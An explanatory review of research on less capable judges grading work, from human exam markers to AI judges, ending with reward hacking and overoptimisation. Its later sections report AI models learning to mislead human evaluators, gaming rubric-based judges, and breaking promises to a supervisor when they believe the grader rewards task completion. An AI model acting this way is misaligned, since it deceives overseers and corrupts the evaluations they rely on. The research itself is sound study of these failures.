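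Less expert judges have done much better at marking school exams. *Towards a new model of marking accuracy* (Suto and Nádas, 2008) compared five groups of markers, with seven to nine people in each, on a biology exam for students of about 16. The groups were experienced examiners, biology teachers, biology graduates, graduates in other subjects, and people without a degree. After practice and feedback, everyone marked the same 50 answers to each of 23 questions, using the official mark scheme.

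The experienced examiners gave exactly the same mark as the principal examiner 94% of the time, compared with 87% for the people without a degree. The other groups fell in between. On 13 of the questions, judges only had to match or spot a small item, such as a word or number, and all five groups were nearly perfect. Almost all the difference came from the ten questions where judges had to evaluate what a student had written.

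On these harder questions, a judge's level of education in any subject predicted accuracy better than their level of education in biology, and both predicted it better than experience of teaching or marking. Suto and Nádas think this is most likely because marking depends on interpreting a mark scheme as its author intended, which is a general academic skill. The groups were small, so the order of these factors is tentative. But their earlier study of mathematics and physics also found that graduates in the subject with no experience marked as accurately as experienced teachers and markers.

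In *Is Teaching Experience Necessary for Reliable Marking?*, Royal-Dawson and Baird (2006) asked the same question about English, where mark schemes leave more to judgment. Fifty-seven people marked papers by 98 pupils who had taken a national test at age 14. The first three columns of figures show how closely each group's marks correlated with the chief marker's, and the last shows the average difference from his total, in marks out of 100.

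| Judges | Whole test | Shakespeare reading | Shakespeare writing | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English graduates | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 7.0 |
| Trainee teachers | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 6.5 |
| Teachers new to marking | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 6.1 |
| Experienced markers | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 6.9 |

Graduates ranked the pupils less accurately on the two Shakespeare tasks, but not on the general reading and writing components. The groups did not differ significantly in how far their marks were from the chief marker's or in how often they gave pupils the same final level, which was about 60% of the time in every group.

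The experienced markers' total marks were about as far from the chief marker's as the graduates' were, although the experienced markers ranked the pupils better. This could happen if more of the experienced markers' error came from severity, which affects the average difference from the chief marker's marks but not the correlation with them. In that case, correcting for severity would help the experienced markers more than the graduates.

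Royal-Dawson and Baird suggest that the Shakespeare tasks required familiarity with what pupils of that age had been taught. They propose assigning questions to judges by type. If a mark scheme can list every acceptable answer to a question, machines or people with no knowledge of the subject can mark the responses. If it can't, judges need to know the subject, and they should be teachers if the question also depends heavily on the curriculum.

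Other evidence from exams fits this proposal. *Mark scheme features associated with different levels of marker agreement* reports that examiners generally agree more when the mark scheme is less subjective, and more on structured questions than on essays. Pointer's *Who should mark our science exams?* found that markers of England's GCSE science exams seemed equally well suited to marking biology, chemistry and physics.

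The largest test comes from English exams in the United States. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) analysed 644,670 scores from live scoring, in which 1,329 judges graded short answers that experts had already scored. The judges' scores differed from the experts' by an average of 0.15 points on a scale from 0 to 2. Judges with more experience or higher degrees were no more accurate, and neither were current teachers. Differences between judges accounted for only 3% of the variation in the size of errors, while differences between answers accounted for 22%. Most of the rest was unexplained.

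Knowledge may still matter. All the judges had a four-year degree and had passed a test that required at least 70% agreement with expert scores on ten answers. This screening may have excluded the people who would have shown the effect of ignorance most clearly. Results on the test predicted later accuracy, though only slightly.

The 22% is more relevant to shared errors, because it means some answers were hard for judges in general. Answers with more varied sentences and more sophisticated vocabulary tended to be scored less accurately, although precise wording made scoring easier. However, the study measured only the size of each error, not its direction. If all the judges score an answer one point too high, they share an error, but the average size of the error is the same if half score it one point too high and half one point too low.

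### Why the exam markers did better

The exam markers got some of their expertise from the mark scheme, in which senior examiners had set out what a good answer contained. Where the scheme listed the acceptable answers, a judge without a degree could apply it almost perfectly. The poetry judges had no mark scheme because the method forbids one. The students' poor result therefore reflects both their lack of expertise and their lack of criteria, and a panel of students with a good rubric might do better. However, ten poets, who also worked without a rubric, agreed with one another much more closely than ten students did.

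Written criteria would help less when students rate teaching. A student filling in the form can check whether a professor covered the syllabus, but not how useful the course will be a year later, because that information doesn't exist yet. Carrell and West could measure that usefulness only because they waited for the later grades.

The exam studies also tested an easier problem than grading an author who knows more than the judge. A graduate who has never taught still knows more than most 14-year-olds, and the senior examiners know more than both. The studies therefore show only that a judge can grade well while knowing less than the examiner who wrote the mark scheme. For a judge to grade a more expert author, someone still has to write a scheme that covers the author's best answers.

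## What audits of AI judges find, and what they cannot find

AI judges are easier to audit than people in one respect, because a language model can score every essay in a collection several times at little cost. In three audits in 2026, researchers fitted rater models to AI judges' scores for school essays, hate speech and news summaries. All three found large differences between the judges and people, but the judges didn't clearly know less than the authors in any of them. The evidence about weaker judges comes from other studies, which compare how well a judge grades a task with how well it does the task itself.

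### Twelve judges and 977 essays

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve language models score 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national high school exam. Each model scored each essay three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Sunkavalli pre-registered the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. The human scores came from websites that correct students' practice essays.

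On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored the essays 30 points higher than people did, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower, a spread of 219 points. Someone choosing a judge by its correlation with human scores would not have noticed this spread, because all twelve correlations were between 0.47 and 0.56. On four sets of English essays, the AI judges' average scores were spread over 15% to 33% of the scale. The two trained people who scored each essay differed by about 1% on average.

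Severity also changed when a provider updated its model. Sonnet 4.6 scored the Brazilian essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 had, so a school that switched versions might conclude that its students' writing had become much worse.

Correcting for severity removed only part of the error. Sunkavalli estimated each judge's offset from 100 essays with human scores, and correcting for it reduced the root-mean-square error from 191 points to 160. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite, one of the harshest judges, wrongly failed 56% of all essays before the correction. Afterwards it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%.

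Averaging many AI judges would not remove the rest. Sunkavalli's variance estimates imply that, once severity is gone, about 77% of the variance in a judge's scores is common to the whole panel. This common part is q + b in the earlier notation. A typical judge's scores correlated 0.52 with the human ones, so the average of an unlimited number of such judges would correlate at roughly

0.52 / √0.77 ≈ 0.59

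The AI scores would then be perfectly reliable, and any remaining gap would come from errors the AI judges share or errors in the human scores. The Brazilian data can't separate the two, because each essay has a single human score from an unnamed marker. Noise in the human scores probably explains much of the gap. On the English essays, the two trained people's scores correlated with each other at only 0.62 to 0.77, depending on the set, and the best AI judge's scores correlated with one person's at 0.51 to 0.69.

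The audit also tested whether severity depends on the quality of the work. On the Brazilian essays, the judges averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth and 216 points below it for the strongest fifth. Some of this pattern is regression to the mean rather than a failure to recognise good writing. An essay can reach the top fifth partly because its marker was generous, and a second marker, human or AI, will usually score such an essay lower.

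Sunkavalli checked for this with the English essays by sorting them by one person's scores and comparing the AI judges' scores with a second person's. The AI judges still compressed the scores on two of the four sets, but not on a third, and they spread the scores out on the fourth, a set of long narratives. A single offset per judge is therefore wrong for some tasks, and the direction of the error depends on the task. Ignorance is an unlikely cause, since school students wrote the essays and most of these models could presumably write better ones.

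### Severity and capability in ratings of hate speech

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) uses the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which 11,143 people rated 50,070 social media comments on ten questions, ranging from how respectful a comment is to whether it calls for genocide. The ratings measure how hateful a comment is, not its author's skill, so nobody in this study was the abler party in the usual sense.

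Sachdeva and Boudol placed nine language models on the scale that the human ratings had established, using 70 comments with more than 200 human ratings each. All nine were less severe than the median person, meaning that they needed less convincing to call a comment hateful.

Sachdeva and Boudol then had a wider set of 33 models rate the same comments and found that severity had a correlation of 0.52 with a general index of AI capability. More capable models were less likely to call a comment hateful. They suggest this may be because training practices have changed over time, more of the recent models reason before answering, or capable models make finer distinctions.

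The last explanation would fit poorly with rater models, which treat severity as a habit unrelated to competence. Suppose a weak AI judge flags sarcastic comments because it misses the sarcasm. The Rasch model would record part of this as leniency and adjust all of that judge's scores by the same amount. The adjusted average would look normal, but the judge would still misread sarcastic comments.

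The study also tested whether the answer options worked as a scale. Most questions had five options, such as "agree" and "strongly agree", and each step up should require a more hateful comment than the step before. When Sachdeva and Boudol fitted a model to the AI ratings of 5,990 comments, the steps for the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide were in the wrong order. If the step from 3 to 4 is easier than the step from 2 to 3, then 3 is never the most likely answer, however hateful the comment is.

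Agreement between the judges did not reveal this problem. The models' agreement on the violence question was 0.758, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Judges can agree well on a broken scale if they all skip the same options. People had trouble with some of these scales too, and the corpus creators had already merged the five genocide options into two.

The AI and human ratings put the comments in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.916, but the AI ratings seem to measure something different for the worst comments. The models applied the questions about violence and genocide more literally than people did, but used the general label "hate speech" more freely. A single severity value per model would average over these opposite tendencies.

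### Cases that are hard for people and for AI

In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) asked whether people and AI judges have trouble with the same cases. They used SummEval, a benchmark of 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles. Eight people had rated each summary for coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency with the article. Seventeen small open models, with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters, then did the same. The summaries came from systems that were at least five years old, so the people, and probably the larger AI judges, were more capable than the systems they were judging.

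Cong and colleagues fitted a many-facet Rasch model to each group's ratings and measured how hard each case was by the average size of the residuals:

hardness = average of |actual rating − expected rating|

The rank correlation between the two groups' estimates was 0.37 for quality but only 0.09 for hardness. Keeping only the three human experts and the seven largest AI judges raised the correlation for quality to 0.69 but left the one for hardness at 0.09.

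The AI judges had the most trouble with factual consistency, where 75% of cases counted as hard for them, compared with 51% for people. For coherence, 35% of cases were hard for the AI judges and 57% for people. A tester who wants people to check the cases that are hard for an AI judge therefore can't select them by asking what people find hard.

The very low correlation for hardness may be partly noise, since a few ratings measure hardness only roughly. A more serious limitation is that hardness measures disagreement within a group, so a summary counts as easy if it contains a false claim that all seventeen models miss.

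All three audits also use human ratings as the standard. They therefore can't detect an error that people and AI judges share, and an error made only by the people appears as the AI judge's error. This risk is tolerable for school essays and old news summaries, which most adults can read and assess. It would be much greater if the authors knew more than the people who supplied the ratings.

### Grading questions that the judge cannot answer

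A more direct test checks whether the judge can do the task, and then how well it grades other authors' attempts. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had financial professionals write 160 business and finance questions with correct answers, and added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six language models answered all 200 questions, and experts marked every answer right or wrong. Five of the six models then judged the same answers.

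The table shows how well each judge's verdicts agreed with the experts', measured by kappa, with separate results for questions the judge had answered correctly and questions it had got wrong.

| Judge | No reference, judge knew the answer | No reference, judge did not | With reference, judge knew the answer | With reference, judge did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
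| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.65 |

Without a reference answer, no judge did much better than chance on questions it had got wrong. Giving judges a correct answer from an expert restored most of their agreement with the experts. With that answer, even Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed with the experts more than GPT-4o did without it.

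Missing knowledge was probably the main problem when GPT-4o graded questions it could not answer correctly. Giving it a reference answer raised its agreement on these questions from 0.16 to 0.81. Authors may also make subtler mistakes on such questions, which would make their answers harder to grade whatever the judge knows, but the reference answer did not make those mistakes any less subtle.

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, dispute that answering and judging are so closely linked. They had eleven models judge answers by three generally weaker models on 21 tasks. At first, their results resembled those of Krumdick and colleagues. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 score of 0.89 on questions it could answer and 0.33 on questions it couldn't. F1 combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of right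 answers that the judge accepts.

Lin and colleagues point out that this comparison is misleading, because the authors also got more of the easy questions right. Suppose a judge always accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Its F1 is 0.84 if 80% of the authors' answers are right but 0.47 if only 20% are, even though the judge is equally skilled in both cases.

Kappa is less sensitive to this problem. In the same example it falls only from 0.35 to 0.26, while GPT-4o's kappa fell from 0.46 to 0.16. Krumdick and colleagues also had judges choose between one right and one wrong answer, so exactly half the answers were right. GPT-4o's kappa still fell from 0.78 on questions it could answer to 0.30 on the others, so most of the effect they found seems to be real.

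Lin and colleagues then correlated whether a judge could answer each question with whether it graded the author's answer correctly, controlling for whether that answer was right. Across three main datasets, the correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 cases and never above 0.5. They conclude that a model's ability to judge is largely independent of its ability to answer.

That conclusion is too strong, because two yes-or-no outcomes can be weakly correlated even when one makes a large difference to the other. If a judge can answer 70% of the questions, and grades 85% of those correctly but only 60% of the rest, the correlation between being able to answer a question and grading it correctly is just 0.27. Being able to answer a question is a poor predictor of whether any single verdict is correct, but it can still have a large effect on the judge's overall accuracy.

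The same study found that all eleven judges accepted too many answers. Averaged over the tasks, the share of answers they accepted was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were right. This leniency lowers a judge's accuracy only slightly when the author is strong. If an author is right 95% of the time, a judge who accepts everything is 95% accurate but catches no mistakes. Testers therefore need to know what share of wrong answers a judge catches, but a strong author supplies few wrong answers from which to estimate it.

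### When judging is easier than answering

Some evidence does favor judges that could not have done the work. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) collected 350 pairs of GPT-4o answers, one right and one wrong, to hard questions about general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. It compared how often a model could solve the problems with how often it could pick the right answer from the pair.

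| Model | Solves the mathematics | Judges the mathematics | Solves the coding | Judges the coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59% | 75% | 74% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61% | 66% | 88% | 64% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38% | 64% | 64% | 26% |

A fourth model, Llama 3.1 405B, was also better at judging mathematics than at solving it, and worse at judging code than at writing it. Tan and colleagues suggest that logical errors in mathematics are easier to identify. A wrong step is visible on the page, whereas a program may look fine and fail on one unusual input. With only 56 mathematics pairs and 42 coding pairs, the percentages are rough.

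The scoring rule also affects these comparisons. Each judge saw every pair twice, with the order of the answers reversed, and got no credit if it contradicted itself. A judge that guessed independently each time would get credit for 25% of pairs, about the same as Gemini's score on coding. If GPT-4o guessed in this way whenever it couldn't tell the answers apart, it recognised the right answer in about 67% of the mathematics pairs. Its advantage in judging over solving then shrinks from 16 percentage points to 8, and its disadvantage in coding grows.

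The rule also affects another finding by Tan and colleagues. They tested reward models, which are trained to give each answer a number. One with 8 billion parameters was right 62% of the time, while the general model it came from was right 41% of the time as a judge. They conclude that developers can train a specialised judge from a weak model to assess a stronger one. But a reward model scores each answer separately, so it can't contradict itself when the order changes, and it would score 50% by guessing. The true improvement is therefore smaller than 21 points. The reward model beat chance overall, so a weaker form of the conclusion holds, except for coding, where it scored exactly 50%.

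Judges had more trouble with the kinds of mistakes they make themselves. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right on 64% of the pairs written by GPT-4o, but on only 45% of a second set it had written itself. Some of this drop came from the second set being harder, since the other models also did somewhat worse on it. The models in both JudgeBench and *Do Before You Judge* are now old, so their accuracy is weak evidence about current judges. The relation between solving problems and judging answers may last longer, because newer judges also grade newer authors.

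### What a correct reference answer can replace

With a reference answer, the judge can check whether an answer matches the reference instead of working out whether it is right. The reference must therefore be correct, which can't be assumed. Krumdick and colleagues checked the GPT-4 reference answers that came with their 40 MT-Bench questions and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

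They also tested several kinds of reference on questions that GPT-4o could answer. Averaged over the five judges, agreement with the experts was as follows:

| Reference | Agreement with experts (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Written by an expert | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and checked by people | 0.61 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Deliberately wrong | 0.21 |

An AI system can write the reference if somebody competent checks it. A wrong reference is worse than none, because judges tend to follow it and reject correct answers. Occasionally a judge noticed the mistake and overruled the reference.

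A judge can also answer the question first and use its own answer as the reference. Lin and colleagues found that this improved grading on MMLU-Pro only for judges that could answer more than about half of the questions. Krumdick and colleagues found that it reduced GPT-4o's agreement from 0.30 to 0.16 when GPT-4o chose between answers to questions it had got wrong. The method is particularly risky when the author is stronger than the judge, because the judge compares the author's answers with its own. This is how the better author scored lower in the earlier example of 100 yes-or-no questions.

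Mathematical proofs are a harder test because a judge has to follow the argument as well as check the result. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) used IMO-GradingBench, which contains 1,000 attempted proofs of olympiad problems, each with an expert grade from 0 to 7 and a reference solution. The study found that a judge given the reference solution did not need to be a strong model to decide whether a proof passed or failed.

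This is good evidence that a reference and a coarse scale can make up for a judge's lack of ability. It applies most clearly to proofs that follow the reference. A judge still has to understand a valid proof that takes a different approach, and the best authors may be the most likely to find one. Open research problems have no reference solution.

*QEDBENCH* (2026) uses university mathematics, up to the early graduate level, instead of olympiad problems. It compares seven AI judges, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, with PhD-level experts. The experts had to revise the grading rubrics repeatedly to match the criteria they actually used. So even when someone can recognise a good proof, it takes further expert work to write down what makes it good.

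### Work with more than one good answer

A reference answer is less useful when good answers can differ. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested this with news summaries. An AI judge given a correct reference summary instead of the article detected errors no better than when it had neither. Giving the judge both removed 82% of the precision it had gained from the article alone. A judge may treat any difference from the reference as a mistake, even though two good summaries can select different facts. A reference did help on questions with a single answer.

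Showing the judge the article or other source material helped much more. In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the AI system replied that the passages it had retrieved did not contain the answer. A judge that saw only this reply approved it all three times, but the same judge found the error when it also saw the passages, one of which gave a price per square foot.

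Kumar and colleagues tested judges with and without the source on a benchmark of claims that should follow from it. They used balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's success rates on good and faulty items, so guessing earns 0.5. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but the difference in price mattered far less than access to the source.

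A missing document is a different problem from a lack of understanding. These judges could read the passages once they had them, but a novice given the full text of an advanced proof may be no better off. Kumar and colleagues at the firm Hosho had written down 83 predictions and tested 81, of which only 32 met the targets they had set. Their measurements are more convincing than the general theory of judges they used to make the predictions.

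Their study also shows that a less capable judge can be enough when the question is narrower. They split each answer into claims and used a small model to check whether each claim followed from the source, rather than asking whether the answer was good. The small model found 93% of the errors, about as many as a language model that also had the source (92%), and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. But it did little better than chance on summaries that paraphrased their source. The method also doesn't assess anything other than claims about the source, such as whether an answer chose the important points.

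In *LitReview Arena* (2026), Zhao, Chen and colleagues recruited 105 researchers to compare drafts of literature reviews on topics the researchers knew. AI drafts won only 23% of the decisive comparisons with human drafts. Ordinary AI judges' rankings correlated 0.467 with the experts', and the mismatch was largest for those broader qualities, a review's structure and its suggestions for research. Giving the judge examples of expert preferences raised the correlation for overall usefulness to about 0.79, close to the consistency among the experts. The experts could supply those examples because they still knew more than the AI authors.

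*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested three language models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. The models earned 70 to 74 points on the knowledge test, where the examiners expected more than 90%. When another model graded the exam, its results differed substantially from the examining committee's.

A judge that lacks information it needs can also make the work worse if the author acts on its comments. Kumar and colleagues had an AI system revise its answers to tasks with explicit requirements, such as a word limit. The first drafts met 84% of the requirements. After revisions based on comments from a judge that had not seen the task, the answers met 70%, and each further round lowered the figure. When the researchers told the system to revise without giving it any comments, the answers met 87%.

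## What changes when the author is trained on the judge's scores

Rater models assume that the work is finished before anyone judges it. A student hands in an essay before it is marked, so a judge's mistake affects only the mark. But AI developers often use scores to shape the work. They have a model write many answers and keep the one with the highest score, or they train the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The author can then gain from an error that all the judges share.

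### How selection divides the gain

Suppose a developer generates 100 answers to a question and keeps the one that scores best. Severity has no effect here, because it lowers all 100 scores equally and leaves the same answer on top. If a large panel has also averaged out the noise, each score is q + b, the answer's true quality plus the shared error. When q and b are independent and normally distributed, the average shared error among answers with a given score is

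mean of b + (score − mean score) × Var(b) / (Var(q) + Var(b))

The fraction is the slope of a regression of the shared error b on the score, which equals their covariance divided by the variance of the score. Because quality q and b are independent, the covariance is Var(b). The fraction is therefore the share of any gain in score that comes from shared error, and the rest comes from quality.

In the earlier example, q had a variance of 1 and b had a variance of 0.5, which gives the scores a standard deviation of 1.22. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen answer scores about 3.1 points above average. The first row below shows a perfect panel for comparison.

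| Variance of shared error | Gain in score | Gain in quality | Gain in shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 1.4 | 2.9 |

In the last row, two thirds of the gain is shared error. The apparent gain grows as the judges get worse, because a larger spread in b gives the developer more to select on. Someone who chose the panel with the largest gain in scores would therefore choose the worst one.

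Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove this result for a simplified case in which the score is true quality plus independent noise. The result implies that quality always rises with the score, only more slowly. Selecting harder on the score would waste some effort on b but never make the work worse.

### Errors that used to be rare

Training changes the range of answers the author draws from, which the simple case assumes is fixed. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a feature that adds 5 points of shared error and lowers true quality by 1 point. A tester who checks the judges against trusted labels on 200 answers has an 82% chance of missing it. Because training reinforces whatever scores well, the feature may end up in nearly every answer. Scores would then rise by about 4 points while quality fell by about 1.

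The tester's calibration was accurate for answers the author wrote before training, but it is not accurate for those written since. Refitting a rater model to the new scores wouldn't reveal this, because every judge makes the same mistake.

AI researchers call this reward hacking. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes an AI judge's score as true reward plus bias plus noise, which is nearly the model used here. It defines reward hacking as the case where training pushes up the bias while true reward stays flat or falls.

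### The rise and fall of a learned reward

Gao and colleagues measured the effect using "gold" scores from a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a substitute for the truth, because collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its choices between pairs of answers, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The gold score rose at first and later fell, which can't happen in the simple case.

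Two formulas fitted the results:

best of n answers: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here d measures how far the author has moved from its original behaviour. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Picking the best of 100 answers gives a d of about 1.9. The coefficient α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly further optimisation erodes it. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

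Larger judges had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. More training labels also helped, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of data. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the judge had learned from. Their experiment does not include mistakes in the labels, such as people choosing an answer that only looks right.

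### When people do the judging

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge models' work from before and after the models were trained on automatic stand-ins for human approval. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether a model had answered a question about a long passage correctly. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct.

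| Task and source of the training scores | Change in approval (points) | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading; judgments of similar answers | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading; general chatbot preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming; two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The last column uses only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the questions can't explain the rise. Laziness can't explain it either, because the students spent slightly longer on the later programs.

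A rater model would record these changes as a fall in the judges' discrimination, although the author had changed, not the judges. In the first row, the judges went from somewhat better than chance to worse than chance. Methods that estimate accuracy without an answer key assume that judges don't fall below chance.

Researchers dispute how far the result applies to normal training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task were never given the passage. The author was given so little of it that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. Training could therefore reward an answer only for sounding right. When they reran the version with general chatbot preferences, using a newer model and the full text, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

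The original authors replied that limited information is part of realistic human evaluation. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, for which the cuts were less severe. They accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead. The two results are compatible, because training on approval can do a lot of good when the judge has the information needed to check the answer and a lot of harm when the judge lacks it. A judge who knows less than the author is closer to the second case.

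### Newer evidence from AI judges

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained models to answer medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini scoring each answer against a rubric. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the models periodically but took no part in training. On a separate medical test, the training judge's score rose to 72%, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% about 240 steps into training and then declined. In science, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak.

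A severity correction can't fix this. Yang and colleagues point out that a fixed bias in either judge would move its whole curve up or down, but could not make one curve fall while the other rises. The stronger judge's errors might have changed during training, but the later answers had also become repetitive and template-like, which supports the simpler explanation that the answers got worse.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tracked how a judge's errors grow. At regular intervals, they took the rubric criteria for which an author had just begun to earn credit and counted those that a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected.

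| Training judge | Medical answers | Science answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weaker) | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (stronger) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of the medical criteria, but this agreement rate did little to predict what followed. In this case, training mostly made the judge's existing kinds of errors more frequent, so examining the early errors might have been useful.

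A stronger judge solved only part of the problem. In the medical run with that judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate, and about 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something. Even judges who apply such a rubric perfectly share an error, because the rubric differs from the construct it is meant to measure.

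### Authors that respond to the grader

An author may pick up a judge's preferences as habits without any idea of who is judging. It may also learn to work out what the judge wants and act on that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for the second in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training.

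They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, in a task that was easier to finish by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
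|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed the same pattern. The late version also sided with the grader more than the early one did on harmless choices of coding style, on average across 14 sets of tasks, though the increase was clear on some sets and uncertain on others. Its choices in conflicts between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed much less. In a separate model, gpt-oss-120b, training that rewarded cheating on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

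Training an author on the judge's scores creates a problem that trusted labels alone don't solve. Scores for the author's work show how it behaves when it holds certain beliefs about the grader. Even if every score is correct, the author may behave differently when it believes that nobody is grading or that the grader wants something else.

### Fresh judges

A judge that wasn't used in training can expose any of the training judge's errors that it doesn't share. Suppose half the variance of b in the selection example is specific to the training judge's model family. The best of 100 answers gains 3.1 points on the training judge's scores and would gain 2.6 on the scores of a judge from another family. The true gain is 2.0, so the second judge reveals about half of the exaggeration.

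Liu, Yu and colleagues found a case where fresh judges failed in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). They trained small judges to imitate a larger one, gpt-oss-120b, and then trained authors on the small judges' scores. Before the authors were trained, two of the small judges agreed with the larger one almost equally well (0.88 and 0.86, where 1 is perfect). Authors trained on the first judge's scores eventually got low scores from the larger judge, while those trained on the second's got very high ones.

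In the second result, one of these authors, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, consistently failed to do what users asked but had learned to produce text that the larger judge scored highly. The result had looked like success until the researchers read more than 100 of the model's answers. On a different benchmark, GPT-4.1, a judge from outside the experiment, preferred this author's creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. People could easily see the failure when they read the answers, but a subtle flaw in an advanced proof would be harder to notice.

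### Repeated recalibration

A tester can also keep checking the judge as the author changes. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) proposes calibrating an AI judge on a few trusted labels, then testing whether the calibrated judge's average error is still zero for each new model. If it isn't, the tester recalibrates or declines to say how good the model is.

The equivalent during training is to collect new labels on the author's latest answers and retrain the judge. Gao and colleagues predicted from their formula that splitting the same amount of reinforcement learning into k rounds would add βd log k to the final gold score. Four rounds would add 1.39βd, and eight would add only 2.08βd. The rounds would not change α, so they would not recover what the author loses to ordinary noise.

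*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of iterated RLHF with small models, using a larger reward model as the gold standard. The gap between the judge's scores and the gold scores narrowed, but the improvement levelled off after three rounds and some over-optimisation remained. Keeping all the old labels worked better than using only the newest ones. Restarting the author from its original state each round was the most reliable, because authors that had over-optimised were hard to recover.

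The new labels in this experiment were correct by definition. If new labels came from people with the same blind spot as before, retraining would bring the AI judge's scores closer to theirs without correcting their shared error.

### Limits on optimisation

The most direct way to limit shared error is to optimise less. In the simple case, this also gives up some quality. Choosing from 10 answers instead of 100 reduces the gain in shared error from 1.0 to 0.6 and the gain in quality from 2.0 to 1.3. Optimising less helps most when quality would otherwise peak and then fall.

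Developers often add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the author moves away from its original behaviour. Gao and colleagues found that this worked like stopping training early and gave no better gold score for the same distance moved. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, a penalty did not prevent reward hacking.

The training judge's score doesn't show when to stop training early. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge. They have the author write answers given the rubric, then measure how much less probability the same model assigns to those answers without it. In all four main runs, this gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. The signal was tested only against the panel's scores, so the test can't show whether it also detects errors that the panel misses.

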